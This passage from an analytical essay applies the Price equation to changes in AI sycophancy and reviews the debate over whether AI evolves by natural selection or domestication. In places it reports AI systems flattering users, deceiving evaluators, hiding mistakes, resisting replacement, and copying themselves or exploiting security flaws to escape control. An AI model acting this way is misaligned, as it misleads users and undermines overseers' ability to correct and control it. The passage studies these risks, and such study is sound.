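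The two differences add up to −3.4, which is 1.6 points short of the actual fall. The gap is the same size as the cross term, since the users who left Family A would have had a less sycophantic model even if they had stayed. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the two causes' contributions add up to the total only when growth and revision are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, even someone who knew everything about the market couldn't say what percentage of the fall each cause produced.

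When a model family leaves the market, nobody can observe the revision it would have received. The analyst needs that revision to calculate what would have happened if the family had kept its users.

The calculation also assumes that removing one cause would have left the other unchanged. Okasha and Otsuka consider this realistic in biology, where an organism's reproductive success doesn't alter its own genes or how faithfully it passes them on. It is much less realistic for AI, since a developer may revise a model because users are leaving. If Family A's users had stayed, its developer might never have cut the score from 20 to 12, in which case the mean without shifts in usage would have been higher than 9.9.

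Growth and revision can also have a common cause. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that makes its carriers more fertile but also sends them to places with high radiation, where they survive less well and their genes mutate more. None of the terms then corresponds to a single process. A large investment could have a similar role for an AI developer if it paid for lower prices and a new round of training in the same month. Measured growth and revision would rise together, although neither caused the other.

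Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, argues that Okasha and Otsuka don't take this problem seriously enough. He objects that they set hidden common causes aside for simplicity, even though their own work suggests that these causes can make the effects impossible to estimate. The objection is serious for AI because outsiders know little about companies' budgets, computing capacity and deals with distributors.

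Splitting the sorting term into movement between developers and movement within them doesn't remove the need for causal assumptions, because selection at one level can have side effects at another, as Vrba and Gould warned. Okasha and Otsuka use George Williams's example of a herd of fast deer, which may do better than a slow herd only because each deer benefits from its own speed. Similarly, users might choose individual models only for their speed. A developer with many fast models would then gain share, and if those models flattered more than average, the term for movement between developers would be positive even though users had no preference for that developer or for flattery.

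### A small sorting term can hide users' influence

Users may care about a trait even when the sorting term is close to zero, because other causes can cancel out the trait's effect on usage. If flattery attracted 10% of all usage to a model family and a price rise drove the same amount away, the family's share wouldn't change.

Users can also change a model without leaving it. Suppose Family A has half of all usage and a flattery score of 20. Its developer learns from a survey that a fifth of its users are about to leave because they dislike the flattery, so it retrains the model to score 10, and everyone stays. The sorting term is zero and the within-lineage term is 0.5 × −10 = −5. Now suppose no user minded the flattery and the developer retrained the model because its own staff objected. The usage shares and trait scores are the same as before, so the terms are again zero and −5, even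 though users caused the change only in the first case.

Developers learn what users want from ratings, from trials of new versions and from the customers they lose. Ratings mattered in one well-documented case, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model with an added reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That May, it wrote that such ratings can favor more agreeable replies. It believed that the added signal and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, but after the launch people complained about its excessive praise, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

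Users' reactions therefore probably helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic and then helped reverse the change. Neither step required anyone to switch assistants, so both belong to the within-lineage term. A study comparing only early April with late May would have missed the episode.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and described the ratings only as a likely contributor, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from them. It also doesn't justify attributing every revision to users, because a developer may revise a model to cut costs, satisfy a regulator or follow its own view of good behavior. To separate these motives, researchers would need records of why the developer made each change, such as the reward signals it used and the trial results it had when it decided to launch.

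### Research designs that could identify causes

**Regression on several traits.** If low prices and flattery tend to go together, researchers can look for families that have one without the other. Frank links the Price equation to a method of this kind that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983 for measuring selection on correlated traits. It estimates the relation between fitness and each trait while holding the other measured traits constant. Consider four families whose scores don't change:

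| Family | Price | Score | Share of usage | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Low | 20 | 40% → 60% | 1.5 |
| F | Low | 10 | 10% → 17% | 1.7 |
| G | High | 20 | 10% → 3% | 0.3 |
| H | High | 10 | 40% → 20% | 0.5 |

These users mildly disliked flattery but accepted it to save money. The sorting term is +1.3, and a regression on sycophancy alone gives a slope of +0.052 per point, because the cheaper families tended to be more flattering. At each price, the more flattering family did worse. A regression on both traits finds that a low price adds 1.2 to fitness and each point of sycophancy subtracts 0.02. The sorting term is therefore the sum of +1.8 from the link between low prices and flattery and −0.5 from sycophancy itself.

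The −0.5 is a causal effect only if the regression includes everything else that affects growth and is correlated with sycophancy, including capability, defaults and marketing. With a dozen families and a dozen possible causes, many combinations of effects would fit the data equally well. Repeating the measurement each week adds less information than it seems to, because a family that was cheap and flattering last week is usually still both. Data from several markets would help more, especially if the same family is expensive in one and cheap in another.

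When a provider changes a price and leaves the model alone, users who then switch can't be responding to a change in that model's behavior. In the four-family example, researchers could check whether a price cut for Family H attracts about as many users as the regression predicts. If it attracts far fewer, some of the growth that the regression attributed to price must have had another cause. The main difficulty is timing, because a provider may cut prices the same week a rival launches a better model. One remedy is to compare customers who pay by the token with flat-fee subscribers, who see the same launch but save nothing from the cut.

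An outage makes people try another model for reasons that usually have nothing to do with sycophancy. If many of them keep using the substitute after the outage ends, habit probably explains part of the original family's share. Outages could also test the effect of sycophancy when a routing service chooses the fallback model. Researchers would count how many users still use the fallback a week later, and compare those sent to a flattering model with those sent to a less flattering one. This works only if the assignment doesn't depend on users' preferences, so researchers would have to exclude customers who picked their own fallback. Automated jobs would also provide little evidence, because nobody reads most of the replies.

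When a provider retires a model, its users have to choose another. If two replacements have similar prices and abilities but one is more flattering, researchers can see which one users prefer. Retirements that the provider scheduled long in advance are the best cases, because a retirement that follows a fall in usage, as GPT-4o's did, mainly affects the people who most wanted the old model. If the provider automatically moves everyone to a successor, users haven't chosen that first shift, so researchers have to look at who leaves afterward.

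The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which a provider randomly assigned new users to one of two versions that differed only in sycophancy. Price, marketing and capability would be the same for both groups. Suppose one version scores 20 on sycophancy and the other 10, each gets 10,000 users, and after three months 62% of the first group and 60% of the second are still active. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, so sycophancy has slightly increased the number who stay.

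The scores of the cheap and expensive families at the beginning of this section also differed by 10 points. If staying translates directly into growth, the same effect of flattery would give the cheap family 62 ÷ 60 = 1.033 times the growth of the expensive one. That would raise its share from 40% to about 40.8% in three months, which accounts for 0.08 points of the 2.0-point sorting term. The experiment would confirm that users select for flattery, but it would also show that something else caused nearly all of the shift.

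Making two versions that differ only in sycophancy is difficult, because training a model to flatter less may also make it colder, briefer or more accurate. Researchers could reduce sycophancy in several ways, such as by changing the system prompt in one trial and the training in another, and check whether users respond similarly. They would also need to run the trials for long enough, because a short one might measure how people first react to praise and miss how they feel once they get it for everything. OpenAI's small trials in April 2025 suggested that users liked a version the company soon had to withdraw. An experiment inside one company's product can show who stays with it, but not whether less flattery would attract people from a rival. Testing that would require a service that offers several companies' models and can randomize which one new users see first.

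## Would the result show whether AI change is Darwinian?

The question of whether users select for flattery is part of a larger dispute about whether AI systems evolve by natural selection and whether people can control the outcome. One possible test is to compare the sorting term with the within-lineage term. If the sorting term is larger, behavior changes mainly because usage shifts from some model families to others, which is the variational change that Lewontin saw in Darwin's theory. If the within-lineage term is larger, the change is transformational, because it comes mainly from developers revising their models.

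The result would answer that narrow question but settle little of the larger dispute, because the two sides disagree mostly about who does the selecting, and both could accept either result.

### Competition and imitation

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favor AIs that deceive people and seek power. He relies on three conditions that Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

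- **Variation:** the members of a population differ.
- **Retention:** later members resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

An analyst could check all three of Lewontin's conditions with the data used for the split. In the three-family example, the families started with different sycophancy scores (20, 10 and 5) and grew at different rates. After the revisions they scored 12, 9 and 6, keeping their order even as the gap between highest and lowest shrank from 15 points to 6. The example therefore meets the conditions, yet revision accounted for at least half of the fall in the mean under every formula. The conditions require only some variation, resemblance and difference in growth, so meeting them doesn't show how much of the change came from shifts in usage, which is what the split measures.

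A small sorting term therefore wouldn't refute Hendrycks's claim that natural selection applies to AI, though it would seem to count against his stronger claim that it "may be a dominant force in AI development". He could reply that traits also spread by imitation, since on his account retention doesn't require copying or reproduction.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Many people left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Chrome, which is sorting. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. For people who stayed with Microsoft, this switch was a change within a lineage, but Hendrycks counts it as a further success for Chrome in spreading its information.

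The same could happen with AI. Suppose two model families each have half of all usage and score 20 and 10 for sycophancy. The developer of the first copies the second's training method, and the first family's score falls to 10. The mean falls from 15 to 10 although no user has switched, so the sorting term is zero and the within-lineage term is −5. If the units were training methods instead of families, the second method's share would have grown from 50% to 100%, and the whole fall would count as sorting. Researchers can't test this version of Hendrycks's argument with usage records, because they would need to know which developers copied which methods.

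In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more precise set of conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They require the trait to be a partial cause of its own spread, so a large sorting term wouldn't show that they were met without evidence from an experiment or something close to one. They also require retention "without developmental bias", which means roughly that offspring don't all depart from their parents in the same direction. OpenAI's training against sycophancy, by contrast, pushed in one direction. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so natural selection could still occur if they weren't met, but Hendrycks couldn't use them to infer it.

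### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, since breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result, the opposite of the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. Boudry and Friederich argue that his conclusion depends on *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

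They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, current AI is domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release. GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

GPT-4o's retirement fits parts of both accounts. Hendrycks expected people to become attached to charming AIs and outraged at suggestions of destroying them. Users' protests brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT six months later.

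Boudry and Friederich also take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that an evolving population can be more or less Darwinian. AI is less Darwinian than most populations of organisms because developers borrow from each other, which mixes the lines of descent, and because engineers can make large changes whose effects they partly foresee.

A dominant within-lineage term would fit this picture of deliberate design but would expose a weakness in the comparison with breeding. An owner can make dogs gentler by breeding the gentle ones, which is variational change, or by training each dog, which is transformational change. If most change in AI came from revising existing families, developers would be acting more like trainers than breeders, at least at the level of families. Boudry and Friederich could reply that developers control reproduction in both cases, which is all that domestication requires.

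In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish *breeder* scenarios, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. One such environment is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

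Müller and colleagues find breeding less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do, because developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easily the animals can be controlled. Unless control is perfect, attempts to restrict AI reproduction would also favor systems that can evade the restrictions, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

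A dominant within-lineage term wouldn't count against their account either. They expect evolving AI to inherit acquired traits and to improve itself by design, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Both the inheritance and the self-improvement would appear as change within a lineage.

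In a letter to *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". He had made the case at greater length in an earlier essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. When developers find deceptive behavior, they retrain their models against it, which he calls domestication "working as advertised".

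Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability but argue that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

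In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also chose animals by their outward traits, long before anyone understood genetics. He adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This second claim is partly empirical. If an experiment showed that a model family gained users because it misled them about the quality of its answers, the family's spread would depend on deception, whether or not the model had any goal.

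### Selection inside training

One objection to the test is that a change within a lineage can itself result from selection. Suppose Family A's developer trained four candidates to replace the version that scored 20. They scored 18, 14, 12 and 8, and the developer released the one that scored 12 because it wrote the best code. The candidates' average was 13, so training lowered the score by 7 points on average, and selection among the candidates lowered it by 1 more. Outsiders would see only that the revision lowered the score by 8 points.

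Some development methods involve many generations of selection. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to create a modified version of one of them, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Success on those tasks largely determines which agents produce further versions. If a company released the best agent as an update to its coding assistant, all those generations would appear as a single revision. Boudry classes the method as breeding because people chose the tasks.

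Selection can also act within a single AI model. The safety research group Redwood Research has published a *behavioral selection model*, which treats an AI's behavior as the product of many cognitive patterns, such as motivations and habits. A pattern gains influence if training reinforces the behavior it causes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so the patterns behind those replies spread within the model.

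Suppose that when a user is wrong, Family A's model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Training rewards corrections until the model agrees only 12% of the time. Neither habit has changed, but correcting has partly replaced agreeing. The 8-point fall is all sorting if the units are habits, but all within-lineage change if the units are model families. Soubki and colleagues' experiment, which applied the Price equation to replies during training, measured selection at roughly the level of habits.

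The behavioral selection model also implies that training can't select between patterns that produce the same behavior. A model might correct users because it tends toward accuracy or because it seeks reward, and both patterns would spread if corrections earned reward. A sycophancy score also can't show which pattern caused the corrections. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry about judging AI by outward behavior.

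Given this objection, a dominant within-lineage term doesn't show that there was no selection, but it can still show that users' movement between families contributed little. A developer with records of its unreleased candidates could use the recursive form of the Price equation to separate the effect of choosing among candidates from the changes that training made to each one.

### Learning fits the equation too

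The equation applies just as well to processes that nobody would call evolution. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for natural selection and many learning methods:

change = (metric × force) + bias + noise

The derivation starts from the covariance form of the Price equation and has four steps:

1. Write the covariance term in its regression form, as a slope multiplied by the trait's variance. Frank calls the slope the *force* and the variance the *metric*, because the variance sets how far a given force moves the mean.
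2. Call the equation's second term the *bias*. It covers changes in the members themselves.
3. Add a term for random noise.
4. Let the members become more and more alike until they are almost a single point. The slope becomes a gradient, which gives the direction in which performance improves fastest, and some other measure of scale replaces the variance.

The result describes a step of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. A model's weights can therefore follow the same formula as a population even though there is only one model. Some training methods come closer to a real population. Stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients from a batch of samples, and Frank calls it a "quasi-population" method.

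Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, also fits. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair, with a 50% chance of heads, or bent, with a 90% chance. She gives heads a 70% chance overall. The coin lands heads, which is more likely if it is bent, so she now gives the bent coin a probability of 64% and the fair one 36%. The chance she gives heads on the next toss rises to 75.7%.

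In the Price equation, the two hypotheses are the members, her degrees of belief are their shares, and their predictions are the trait. Neither prediction has changed, so the sorting term accounts for the whole rise of 5.7 points, even though the only thing that has happened is that one person has learned something about a coin.

Frank calls the two forms of the Price equation "simply notational descriptions for change", so a good fit to AI usage data would not be evidence of evolution. The gambler example also shows that a dominant sorting term isn't enough to distinguish evolution from learning. A market that shifts usage toward better models could equally be learning which models are better.

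The sizes of the two terms still differ between a market where users switch among unchanged model families and one where users stay with the same family and developers retrain its models.

### Who does the selecting?

Breeding produces sorting just as natural selection does. If a breeder allows only the gentlest dogs to reproduce, gentle dogs become more common without any dog changing. A large sorting term would therefore fit both Hendrycks's account of natural selection and Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication.

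Separating the shifts that users choose from those that providers impose would help a little. When a provider withdraws a model and moves everyone to another, it is acting like a breeder. When users move by themselves, the two sides interpret the result differently. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that a market with many users, hobbyists and competitors resembles ecology more than animal breeding. Boudry replies that medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, most of whom followed no central plan. More data on usage shares wouldn't resolve this, because the two sides can agree about who moved and still disagree about whether to call it breeding.

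Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's category of *unconscious selection*, which falls between natural selection and deliberate breeding. In unconscious selection, people favor certain animals or plants without intending to change the breed. Similarly, users who switch to a cheap model that happens to flatter them choose it deliberately, but nobody intends the resulting rise in average sycophancy.

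Sycophancy is also a poor trait for distinguishing the two accounts, because both can explain its spread. Hendrycks expects AIs to succeed partly by seeming useful when they aren't, and flattery can help them do that. Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI toward obedience, to the point of sycophancy. A better trait would be one that helps a model spread against the wishes of the people selecting it, such as hiding its mistakes or resisting replacement. If model families with such a trait kept gaining usage because of it, despite developers' efforts to remove it, the comparison with domestication would be much weaker.

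The reverse finding would be good evidence for Boudry and Friederich. They point out that commercial flying became safer under competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. If models that hid their mistakes lost users once the problem became known, competition in AI would be working the same way.

Usage shares could miss an ecosystem scenario altogether. An AI that copied itself onto other people's computers might have no users, so it would have no weight in a usage-weighted mean. Researchers would have to measure its share of running copies or computing power instead.

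Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest what else to look for. They argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without measurable thresholds. Their proposed assessment would check whether an AI system can do the following:

- create new copies or instances of itself
- pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code
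- produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- face selection, whether from benchmarks, users or attempts to shut it down
- reach computers, online services or robots that let it act

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory, tools and merged models. Those records would help fill in the ancestry table needed for the split. The checks on copying and access relate more directly to blind selection than the size of the sorting term does.

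### Fixing the level in advance

These objections would succeed if an analyst could choose the units after seeing the result. The analyst could then call the same fall in sycophancy variational by using habits as the units, transformational by using families, or either one by using versions, depending on the conclusion they wanted.

The remedy is to specify the units, successor links, trait, usage measure, dates and meaning of "dominates" beforehand. One possible rule is that a term dominates if it is at least twice as large as the other, ignoring signs, wherever the analyst puts the cross term. Under that rule, the verdict for the three-family example would be "mixed", because revision and sorting each contributed 2.5 points under Price's formula, while revision was more than four times as large as sorting under the formula of Baily and colleagues.

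With these choices fixed, the split can show whether people receive less flattery mainly because they moved to other developers' models or mainly because developers revised the models people already used. The rough calculation for browser visits favored revision under its milder assumptions, but faster shifts in usage on OpenRouter could favor sorting there. A general conclusion about "AI change" would have to cover both markets.

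Fixing the level in advance stops researchers from choosing one that favors their conclusion, but that level won't suit every question. A study of competition between companies should use developers as the units, while anyone who suspects that selection happens during training needs the training records. Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller make claims about several levels, so a result at one level can weaken part of an argument without settling all of it.

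### A theory of self-designing AI

The Price equation can also be part of a predictive theory. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. He starts with a standard model from biology, in which types reproduce at different rates and their offspring mutate, and derives from it a Price equation with a selection term and a mutation term.

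If the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation, the change in average fitness equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This is a version of Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*. Suppose two types each make up half of a population and have fitnesses of 1 and 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in the next generation. Average fitness can't fall under these conditions, because a variance is never negative.

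Mutation removes that guarantee. The fitter type produces 75% of the offspring, so if those offspring have a fitness of 2 instead of 3, the mutation term is 0.75 × −1 = −0.75. Average fitness then falls by 0.25.

Harris replaces biological mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Under these assumptions, fitness can fall forever, because a single line of programs could produce worse and worse successors.

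A program's long-run success therefore depends on how well its descendants do. Harris measures this with a *lineage exponent*, the average growth per generation with growth compounding over time. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 grows fourfold every two generations. One that stays at 2.4 grows 5.76-fold in the same time and overtakes it, even though the first lineage's fitness averages 2.5 across generations.

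To show that fitness will reach its highest attainable value, Harris must also assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, the model then predicts selection for both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power based on objective tasks instead of human judgment.

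Harris assumes fitness values and the probabilities of each successor, then derives the future population from them. A measurement starts from observed shares and scores, and its terms add up whatever happens. Harris's predictions, however, could be wrong, for example if evaluators become better at detecting deception. The model doesn't allow for this because its AIs can't adapt to people's behavior. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't represent the borrowing between developers that Boudry and Friederich describe.

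Researchers could still test some of the theory's assumptions by measuring whether models that deceive evaluators receive more computing power, and how closely successors resemble their predecessors. But a dominant within-lineage term wouldn't refute the theory. That term includes the designs that AIs produce for their successors, so this kind of evolution could consist largely of changes counted as revision.

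### Possible results

The first six rows of this table are results of the split itself. The last two need other evidence.

| Result | What it would support | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting dominates, mostly through users' choices | A variational account of change among the chosen lineages | That the trait caused the shifts, or that selection was blind |
| Sorting dominates, mostly through providers' decisions | A variational account in which companies act like breeders | What users prefer |
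| Within-lineage change dominates | A transformational account of change among the chosen lineages | That no selection took place during training, or that developers ignored rivals and users |
| Both terms are large and have opposite signs | Shifts in usage and revision work against each other | That either account is sufficient |
| Both terms are close to zero | The average score is stable | That other traits are stable, or that no opposing causes canceled out |
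| Sorting dominates among versions, but within-lineage change dominates among developers | Most change comes from companies replacing their own models | That AI change is Darwinian, or not, at every level |
| An experiment finds that the trait itself attracts users | Selection for the trait | That the selection is blind, or that the trait will keep spreading |
| Copies that no person started use a growing share of computing power | An ecosystem scenario | Which traits helped the copies to spread |
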